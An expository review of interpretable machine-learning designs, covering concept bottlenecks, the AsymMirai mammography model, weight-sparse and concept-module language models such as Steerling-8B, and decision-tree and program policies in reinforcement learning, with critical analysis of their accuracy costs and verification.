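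Another approach is to use so few concepts that a person can check them all. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of unnamed patterns found in a network and trains a black-box teacher on the same network. It builds a concept bottleneck by repeatedly adding the pattern that best explains where the bottleneck and the teacher disagree, and names the chosen patterns only at the end. On six image collections, none of them the full ImageNet, accuracy stayed close to the teacher's with far fewer concepts than earlier methods needed. The researchers still want a person to check the names, since a pattern with a sensible name can track a misleading coincidence.

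Poor image quality can also make the concepts unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues badly degraded ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar faults, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of the images. The models still produced normal-looking explanations even as their average accuracy fell to between 27% and 35%. On moderately degraded images, removing the least stable concepts and refitting the last layer recovered about one percentage point of accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate than all three bottlenecks on those images too.

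### Predicting breast cancer from mammograms

In medicine, a readable last step can be useful even without a list of named concepts. Mirai is a black box that uses standard mammograms to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. According to Diagnostic Imaging, it processes the images with a convolutional network and combines the results with a transformer. Researchers at Duke, where Rudin works, suspected that Mirai relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts.

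They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, to test this. RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, explains that the model keeps the first part of Mirai's deep network and replaces the rest with a part that compares matching areas of the two breasts and bases the risk on how much they differ. The paper *AsymMirai* describes an evaluation on 210,067 past mammograms from 81,824 Emory patients.

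| Prediction | AsymMirai's AUC (95% interval) | Mirai's AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
| Cancer within five years | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |

*AsymMirai* (2024) describes this performance as similar, but both differences were statistically significant. The simpler model lost about 15% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and nearly a quarter at five years. A screening program would have to decide whether to accept that many more wrongly ranked patients.

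The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so AsymMirai's scores account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's. This supports the idea that Mirai relies on asymmetry, but much of the remaining variation could come from other signs that the simpler model misses.

AsymMirai did much better on 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue over time, with an AUC of 0.92 for predicting cancer within three years. This group is small and was selected by the model's own behavior, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work for most patients. But it suggests that a radiologist could have more confidence in a warning when the model keeps highlighting the same tissue.

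A radiologist can see which area raised the predicted risk and compare it with the other breast. But the deep network still determines what counts as a difference, so the radiologist may not be able to tell which feature of the tissue raised it.

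## Language models built to be interpretable

Some language models end in a readable step much like the ones in image models, and one group has gone further by simplifying the whole network. All of these models are too large to fit on a card, so the useful comparison is between a constrained network and an ordinary one. This comparison is easier to make for language than for images because nearly all language models train on some version of the same task.

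### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. The loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it a 5% chance has a loss of 3.0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

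No short set of rules predicts the next token nearly as well as a large network. The next token can depend on grammar, a fact about chemistry, a sum, or a name from three pages earlier. Even a table of how often each token follows each other token would need 10 billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and it would account for only the previous token. Text is noisy, in that many words could follow "she opened the", but noise helps simple models mainly when data is scarce, and large language models train on trillions of tokens.

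The interpretability cost of a language model comes in two currencies. One is extra loss at equal compute, where compute means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The other is extra compute for equal loss. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, provide a rough exchange rate. They trained small, ordinary left-to-right models with different amounts of compute, and the best loss fell approximately as

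loss ∝ compute^(−0.06)

Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 4%. A design with 5% higher loss would need about 2.3 times the compute to make up the difference. The rate will differ somewhat for other data and larger models.

### Setting almost every weight to zero

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to do several unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this in transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and usually kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

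A network with so few connections has little room to spread one idea across many neurons. The researchers also gave it a table of how strongly each token predicts the next one, so that it wouldn't use its few weights to memorize common pairs. Such a table is practical for a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and anyone can look up an entry.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, called a circuit. The program switched off neurons and channels by freezing each at its average value, and it aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

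On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged the network's performance on that circuit's task, so the network was using it.

### How a network closes a quotation

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. Gao and colleagues traced how one sparse network gets this right:

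1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that layer gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
3. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, finds the position that the first neuron marked. It copies the second neuron's number from there to the end of the string.
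4. A positive number raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative number raises the score of a single one.

The whole circuit has nine connections. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), adds that these connections can do the task without the rest of the model. Unlike a surrogate, this explanation describes the steps the network itself takes.

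Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The network determines whether to close one list or two nested ones by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average, and the network did fail to close both brackets when the researchers made the inner list long enough. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, making the network close two brackets instead of one. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, so studying a sparse network can reveal something about networks that researchers can't interpret directly.

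These three circuits are the best cases. The researchers chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a working day studying each by hand. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in closing quotations. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other parts that the short account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing a component at its average is a lenient test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which any supposedly irrelevant component may take any value it normally takes.

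### Why sparse networks cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At the exchange rate above, giving an ordinary model that much extra compute could lower its loss by roughly a quarter to a third.

Much of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse network's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for solid blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Better software could recover some of the loss. Many neurons also become inactive during training, which the researchers hope to fix. But they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training an interpretable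 frontier model this way is infeasible.

Making a network larger can restore some of its ability. When the researchers enlarged a network while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. But they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest language models have many billions.

They have therefore started using sparse networks to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse network alongside a small ordinary network, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal values. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. OpenAI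 sees this approach as one way around the inefficiency of sparse networks, along with finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. But a bridged network that explains an ordinary one is a kind of surrogate, so it again matters how faithfully it represents the network it explains.

### Steerling-8B's concept module

The startup Guide Labs took an approach that requires far fewer resources, leaving the network unchanged and making only the last step readable. In February 2026, it released a model with 8 billion parameters, which it describes in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first that can trace any token it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The model, which Madsen and colleagues built and describe in detail in their paper, fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right.

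Like other language models, it turns the text around each position into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and then computes a score for every possible token from that list. Guide Labs put a concept module between these two steps. The module splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, which the module multiplies by a strength between 0 and 1. There are 33,732 named concepts, such as topics and tones of voice, and 101,196 unnamed ones that the model found for itself. For any one token, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The step from hidden state to score is a weighted sum, so the score splits in the same way:

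score = named part + unnamed part + remainder part

Suppose the word "bank" gets a score of 5.0, with 1.5 from named concepts, 3.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Anyone can list the named concepts that make up the 1.5 and see how much each added.

The split is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this danger. To keep the remainder small, they penalized concepts that reconstructed the hidden state poorly and randomly dropped parts of the remainder during training. By their measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions in the finished base model.

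That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the "bank" example, concepts would account for 90% of the score, but named concepts would account for only 30%. A reader who wants to know why the model chose a word may find that most of the answer is a list of concepts identified only by number.

### Do the names mean what they say?

Guide Labs used models to label its training data because the text ran to over a trillion tokens, too many for people to label. A language model tagged a sample of passages, and software grouped the millions of tags into concepts. The language model then named the groups, and a smaller model applied the names to the full training data.

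To check the names, Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts and showed people the words most strongly associated with each. In 55% of responses, people said the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% they called them incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names written by other people, so the machine-written names seem about as good as human ones. This comparison tested only whether a name suits a group of words. To test whether the trained model uses the concept in that sense, the researchers had a language model rate how well each name matched the tokens that the concept's list of numbers favors most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

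The labels are also coarse. During most of the training, they recorded only that a concept appeared somewhere in a passage. If a concept has strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, training compares the passage's label with the chance that it appears at least once:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

The label can't show which of the three tokens expresses the concept, so its strength on a single token is partly a guess.

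Leakage is also possible, as in image models with a concept bottleneck. Early in training, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's concept strengths with the labels, which discourages leakage, but they phased this out so that the model would learn to rely on its own. They also penalized overlap between named and unnamed concepts. This overlap, by their measure, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after they trained the model to follow instructions, so the named concepts may describe the instruction-following version less cleanly.

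In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, an outside critic doubts that the concepts explain the model's choices at all. The critic objects that training the concept strengths to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The post responds only to the release announcement and asks experts for their views, so the objection is an untested suspicion.

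The formula gives the suspicion some support. As long as the remainder stays in, the three parts add up to the hidden state the network had already computed. If the module gets a concept's strength wrong, the remainder absorbs the error, so the explanation changes but the prediction does not. How much the concepts matter therefore depends on how well the model works without the remainder. Guide Labs said in its release announcement that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in the paper, smaller models trained without a remainder lost enough ability that the team kept it.

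Experiments that steered the model towards a concept are better evidence that the concepts affect its output. The researchers added a concept's list of numbers to the network's internal state and had a language model rate the concept's presence in the resulting text from 0 to 2. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, the average rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, and further training designed for this purpose raised it to 1.25. These lists of numbers can therefore influence what the model writes, but the experiments don't prove that a particular concept caused a particular word when the researchers didn't intervene.

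The other two kinds of tracing are less exact. Guide Labs traces a token to the prompt using integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, although the model's training on blanks gives the method a more sensible starting point than usual. It traces a token to training data by searching for passages that resemble the output. In its release announcement, Guide Labs refers to training data that "drove the output", but in the paper it claims only similarity.

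### Is the cost fixed?

The most important claim in the paper is that interpretability adds a small, fixed cost that does not grow as models get larger. To test it, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module. Some wrote from left to right and others filled in blanks. The exponent in this table shows how fast loss falls with compute, and the floor is the estimated loss that no amount of compute could get below, with a 90% interval:

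| Models | Exponent | Floor on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Filling blanks, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Filling blanks, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

These results show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't show a fixed one either, because two curves with different exponents can't stay a constant distance apart. Extrapolated, the curves imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues explain the steeper curves more plausibly by noting that the concept library is the same size in every model. It takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts do badly because the library takes up so many of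 their parameters, and much of the improvement in larger models comes from the library's shrinking share. That share would stop shrinking if Guide Labs enlarged the library, which it hopes to expand to millions of concepts.

The paper tests each type of model at four levels of compute, which span about 50-fold overall and at most 31-fold for any one type, although the paper refers to three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models. Madsen and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, which would have directly measured any performance lost to the interpretable design.

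They did use the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The best prediction was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is close for such a long extrapolation, but a 4% error is equivalent to roughly doubling the compute at the exchange rate above. A prediction this rough could miss a drop in performance that a developer would care about.

Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The most useful test would compare two models, each with several billion parameters, that are identical except for the concept module.

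### Steerling-8B against ordinary models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B was about 11% below them in relative terms, or six percentage points. Separating the two mathematics benchmarks from the other five gives a less flattering picture:

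| Model | Five general benchmarks | Two mathematics benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 61.8% | 26.2% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 64.0% | 8.7% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64.3% | 11.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 71.1% | 32.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 70.4% | 35.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 66.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.9% | 43.3% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics score, and it has the lowest average of all seven models on the general benchmarks. Its mathematics score depends heavily on its training data. On GSM8K, which tests school-level word problems, it scored 14.0% after its main training and 44.4% after a further stage with more mathematics and code. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the concept module with differences in data, compute and training method.

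Some of those differences hurt Steerling-8B. It was trained with less compute than its rivals. Guide Labs also hid too much of the text late in the main training, and knowledge scores fell. That mistake had nothing to do with interpretability, and the later stage repaired at least some of the damage. LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, is the closest match in design. It scored ten points higher overall but also used more compute.

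The gap is wider for the instruction-following version of Steerling-8B, the kind of model most people use. It averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average for five ordinary models. Guide Labs gave this version only one round of supervised training on example conversations, so more tuning might narrow the gap.

### Other readable designs

The Dual-Stream Transformer, from 2026, keeps two running records for each token. Attention layers update one and the remaining layers update the second, so a person can tell whether a piece of information came from attention. The design also limits how attention heads mix their results. In models with 29 million parameters, loss was 8% higher than in an ordinary transformer under the strictest limit and 2.5% higher under a looser one. Using the conversion above, those increases are equivalent to needing about 3.6 and 1.5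 times the compute. Results from such small models are weak evidence of how much performance the design would lose in models large enough to be useful.

John Hewitt and colleagues' 2023 Backpack language models give each word in the vocabulary several fixed lists of numbers, which tend to capture different senses or uses of the word. To predict the next word, the model takes a weighted sum of the lists for all the words so far. A person can see exactly how much each sense of each word contributed, but not why it got that weight, because an ordinary transformer computes the weights. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million, so it needed about 37% more parameters.

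Some language models use prototypes too. The Prototype Transformer, also from 2026, replaces attention with an exchange of information between the text and a set of learned prototypes, some of which come to represent ideas people can name. Madsen and colleagues describe another design, PRISM, which makes each prediction from a few prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. As with image prototypes, people may disagree about what the matching examples have in common.

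Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models, or CB-LLMs, resemble Steerling-8B on a smaller scale. They use short lists of concepts suited to one task, such as sorting news stories into sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider these lists too narrow for general text. But a short list is easier for a person to check, and it may be enough for an organization that needs a model for one task.

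### How much of the computation each design exposes

This table puts the designs with a measured cost in order, starting with the one that exposes the most:

| Design | What a person can follow | What stays hidden | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Every step, for a few simple tasks | How it does most other things | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | Which components supplied information | What most of that information means | 2.5% to 8% higher loss |
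| Backpack | How much each sense of each earlier word added to the score | How the network chose the weights | About 37% more parameters |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept added to the score | How the network arrived at the concepts | No direct measurement at full size |

The order is a matter of judgment, especially in the middle. A lawyer asking why a model produced a sentence might learn more from Steerling-8B's named concepts than from the routes in a Dual-Stream Transformer. Still, the designs that lose less accuracy mostly leave the difficult computation inside an ordinary network. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that a person could understand all of Steerling-8B.

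All these models are far less capable than the best black boxes. Steerling-8B got 46.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4. Most of that gap comes from differences in size, data and compute, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by being interpretable. But someone choosing an interpretable model today has to accept the whole gap. Gao and colleagues hope for a series of readable sparse models that reaches the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

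## Replacing neural control policies with trees and programs

A classifier makes one prediction per case, but a controller that balances a pole or drives a car acts many times in a row, and each action changes what it faces next. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns such behavior by trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and its return is the total reward it collects in one attempt, or episode. Researchers have tried to replace these networks with decision trees and short programs, and can compare the two by running both on the same task.

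### Why a policy is harder to copy than a classifier

Readable policies are usually distilled from a neural teacher. If a student classifier disagrees with its teacher on 1% of cases, their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. But a student policy that picks the wrong action 1% of the time makes at least one mistake in about 87% of 200-step episodes (1 − 0.99^200). In a pole-balancing task, that mistake may tip the pole further than it ever tipped under the teacher. The student's training data has no examples of that situation, so the student is likely to make another mistake.

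A method called DAgger deals with this by running the student and recording the situations, or states, it reaches. It labels each state with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and refits the student. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) produced about 40,000 student policies and found that DAgger worked better than plain copying on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

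### VIPER

DAgger treats every wrong action as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive:

1. Run the current student and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the teacher acts instead.
2. Ask the teacher for its action in each state, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
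3. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the return the teacher expects from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the return it expects if it takes action a first, and the minimum picks out the worst action.
4. Draw a sample according to these weights and fit a decision tree to it with the standard greedy method.
5. Repeat, and keep the best tree from any round.

Suppose the pole is nearly upright, and the teacher estimates a return of 100 after the best action and 98 after the worst. The weight is the difference, 2. If the pole is about to fall and the worst action would reduce the return from 100 to 5, the weight is 95. A small tree cannot copy the teacher everywhere, so it helps to use its few splits on the states where the choice of action most affects the return.

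On the video game Pong, VIPER matched its teacher's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

A tree of 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 endpoints. The trees in this test were at most 16 questions deep, so a person could trace why the paddle moved up at one moment. But a person could not take in the whole policy, so it is not simulatable. The cart-pole tree has only three nodes, one question and two answers, and it got the maximum return of 200. That score reflects how easy cart-pole is as much as how well VIPER works. Part of the larger trees' size may also come from the fitting, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

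### Trees for control tasks

The easiest tasks for a tree give it a few physical measurements, such as a position, a speed and an angle. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled neural policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average returns, where higher is better:

| Task | Distilled tree | Neural teacher |
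|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain car | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 236 | 262 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker (a two-legged robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees nearly match the neural policies' return on the simple tasks but lose about half of it on the running and walking robots, even though they are already far too large to read. Ringer and Tokic suspect these two tasks need trees with more leaves.

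The share of its teacher's return that a tree keeps can be a misleading measure of the tree's performance. VIPER's half-cheetah tree, which had 9,757 nodes, scored 4,014 to its teacher's 4,189, or 96%. Ringer and Tokic's tree kept only 56% of its teacher's return but scored higher than VIPER's, because its teacher was much better.

They then pruned the trees by removing rarely visited branches, replaying the task and undoing any cut that lowered the return too much. On cart-pole, the tree needed only six leaves. On the lunar lander, a tree with 32 leaves averaged 206, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. But larger trees from earlier in the same pruning run, with around 120 leaves, averaged only about 140 to 160. Returns also varied widely from one landing to the next.

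A distilled tree learns to score well only indirectly, by imitating a teacher. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes SYMPOL, which trains the tree on the reward itself. A tree's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing and doesn't show which way to adjust it. SYMPOL keeps the yes-or-no answers when the tree acts, but computes its adjustments as if the answers changed gradually. A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished tree chooses actions without it.

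| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, up to 8 questions deep | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Grid with a strip of lava | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the distilled trees. SYMPOL's trees roughly matched the neural policy on three of the five physical tasks and beat it on the lava grid, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava" that suit yes/no questions. They failed badly on the lunar lander. Ringer and Tokic's tree could land with 63 nodes, 32 of them leaves. Their lander had continuous thrust, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that SYMPOL's poor score comes at least partly from the training and not from any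 limit on what small trees can do.

### A short program that drives a car

A program can be more compact than a tree because it can do arithmetic and remember recent observations. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that could drive a simulated racing car. They first wrote a template, called a sketch, that allowed only if–then choices between standard engineering controllers. Each controller corrects an error using its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The search then filled in the conditions and the numbers.

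Searching directly for the program with the highest reward worked poorly, because a small edit to a program can make the car hit a wall. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to drive and searched for programs that behaved like it. As in DAgger, they let each new program drive a lap and recorded what the network would have done at every point. When they skipped this step, no program completed a lap on either training track. Searching without the network at all produced a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

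One resulting program controls acceleration using two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)

Anyone can follow the calculation, though it takes some knowledge of control engineering to see why 48.79 is a sensible number.

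The programs were 13% slower than the neural drivers on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But on four tracks not used in training, the programs finished every race, while the neural drivers crashed every time.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write such programs without a template. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had one write a Python controller for each of six Atari games and revise it based on how it played. After PPO, a standard neural method, had trained for 20 million steps, the controllers still beat it on three games and lost on the other three. However, the reported scores are from the best single episode in each run. Most episodes scored below the best one so far, so a controller's average would be lower.

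The revisions are easy to read. An early Pong controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and made the paddle aim more precisely, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

For simulated robots, the language model wrote a list of quantities, such as body posture and forward speed, and a random search fitted the weights that turn them into forces. The half-cheetah controller scored 3,959, far above the baselines in the paper but less than half of what Ringer and Tokic's neural teacher achieved. Scores can also be misleading, as when the humanoid controller scored 473 while drifting slightly backwards, because the task rewards every moment the robot stays up.

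In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) went further and let a coding agent read the source code of each simulated environment. On 15 of 16 tasks, including cooperative battles in the strategy game StarCraft, its programs beat standard neural methods that learn only from experience. In one battle, the program makes a long-range unit retreat when the nearest visible enemy of a certain short-range type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the long-range unit has just attacked. On a grid puzzle with a locked door, the agent needed about 1,800 practice steps to reach the target success rate, while the neural method DreamerV3 needed 400,000.

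The comparison was uneven because the agent was given the rules, while the neural methods had to discover them by playing. The result is useful to someone who has an accurate simulator, but less informative about tasks without one. The agent also did worse on fine physical control from recorded data, with an average normalized score of 60 on running and walking robots, compared with 81 for the best neural method. It trailed on tasks with a robotic hand too. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) found the same weakness in a different system tested on simulated robots. A policy that an agent writes as code is also not necessarily readable. For the half-cheetah, Zhang and colleagues' agent built a statistical model that predicts actions from recorded examples, which is hardly easier to follow than a neural network.

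### Measurements, objects and pixels

All the Atari results above depend on inputs that people can already interpret. VIPER's teacher played Pong from images, but VIPER's tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Ahmed and colleagues used software that turns each frame into a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities, and they state that their method does not learn from pixels.

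Small policies can fail even when their input is a list of objects. Kohler and colleagues found fairly simple policies that solved Pong, which their software described with 20 numbers, but none that solved Seaquest, which took 180. They found that no type of policy was best on every task. Trees tended to do better on Atari games, and small neural networks on simple control tasks.

Their definition of success needs care because they counted the half-cheetah as solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored. They also assessed readability without human readers, by writing each policy out as plain Python and measuring its size and how long it took to choose an action. By size, a small neural network can rate as more interpretable than a tree.

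### Do programs generalize better?

The crashes on unseen tracks became a standard argument for programs. A program that cannot express the accidental details of its training track may learn something that also works on other tracks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler explanation, that the programs drove more slowly.

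The original reward at each moment was

β × (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − speed × (distance from the center)

with β = 1. The researchers retrained the neural driver with β = 0.5, which makes speed worth less. These are the average lap times, with the share of the new drivers that finished in brackets:

| Track | Program | Neural driver, β = 1 | Neural driver, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
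| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious drivers trained on Aalborg beat the program on all three of its tracks and never crashed on the unseen ones, so a neural policy can generalize here. It does so less dependably than the table implies, because the percentages count only drivers that learned to finish their training track, which was 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg.

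Another benchmark, Karel, had compared programs and neural networks with different inputs. In Karel, an agent moves around a grid, and the programs could sense only the neighboring cells. One of the neural policies received the entire grid, so it could learn patterns tied to the grid's size. Another received the same input as the programs but used a more complicated network with a memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network that same input along with its own last action. After training on grids at most 12 cells wide, it got a perfect score on four of five tasks on grids 100 cells wide, while the programs did so on two. Both failed at the fifth task.

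The third benchmark, getting a car out of a tight parking space, gave a less clear result. Two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions in tighter spaces than those used in training, and none of the 15 neural policies did. But both approaches failed most of the time, and the neural policies had a slightly higher average success rate, at 18% to the programs' 16%.

Despite these results, Rajabpour and colleagues think programs have an advantage that the usual benchmarks don't show. They propose tasks that need a data structure, such as a queue of places still to explore. In a maze with few walls, an agent can't rely on following the wall, so it has to remember where it has been. For this task, a language model guided by an evolutionary search wrote a program that used breadth-first search, a textbook method that works on a map of any size. A neural network with memory succeeded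 only about a tenth of the time, even on the small training maps.

This is weak support so far. The program came from a single run, and breadth-first search was surely in the language model's training data. The researchers also acknowledge that the method assumes the agent can jump between distant places in the maze. Still, the example suggests a more plausible version of the claim, which is that programs should generalize better when the solution is an algorithm that a network struggles to learn. When the solution is a smooth reaction to a few sensors, a network given the same inputs and a sensible reward may generalize almost as well.

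### Proving a policy safe and repairing it

A readable policy also allows checks that are difficult or impossible with a large network. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off walls and the player only has to keep it from passing the paddle. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that got the maximum return in 50 test games.

The researchers then tried to prove that the tree could never lose. Within each region of the game, the ball's motion and the tree's response follow linear formulas, so they could write "the ball gets past the paddle" as a set of inequalities. Z3, a program that determines whether such a set has a solution, found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. The researchers used this case to find where the tree chose a bad action, and they added one question at the top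 of the tree to override it. Z3 then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

The neural teacher did not have this flaw, so the flaw came from copying the teacher into a tree. But the researchers had no way to tell whether the teacher had other flaws. Checking a simpler property, whether small changes in the input could change the action, took under three seconds per state for a Pong tree. A leading tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

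Small size explains some of this advantage. Kohler and colleagues could also verify small neural networks, but the time required rose steeply as the networks grew. A proof also covers only the specified property and model of the physics. For example, Bastani and colleagues' proof that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole up applies only to the first ten time steps of a simplified model.

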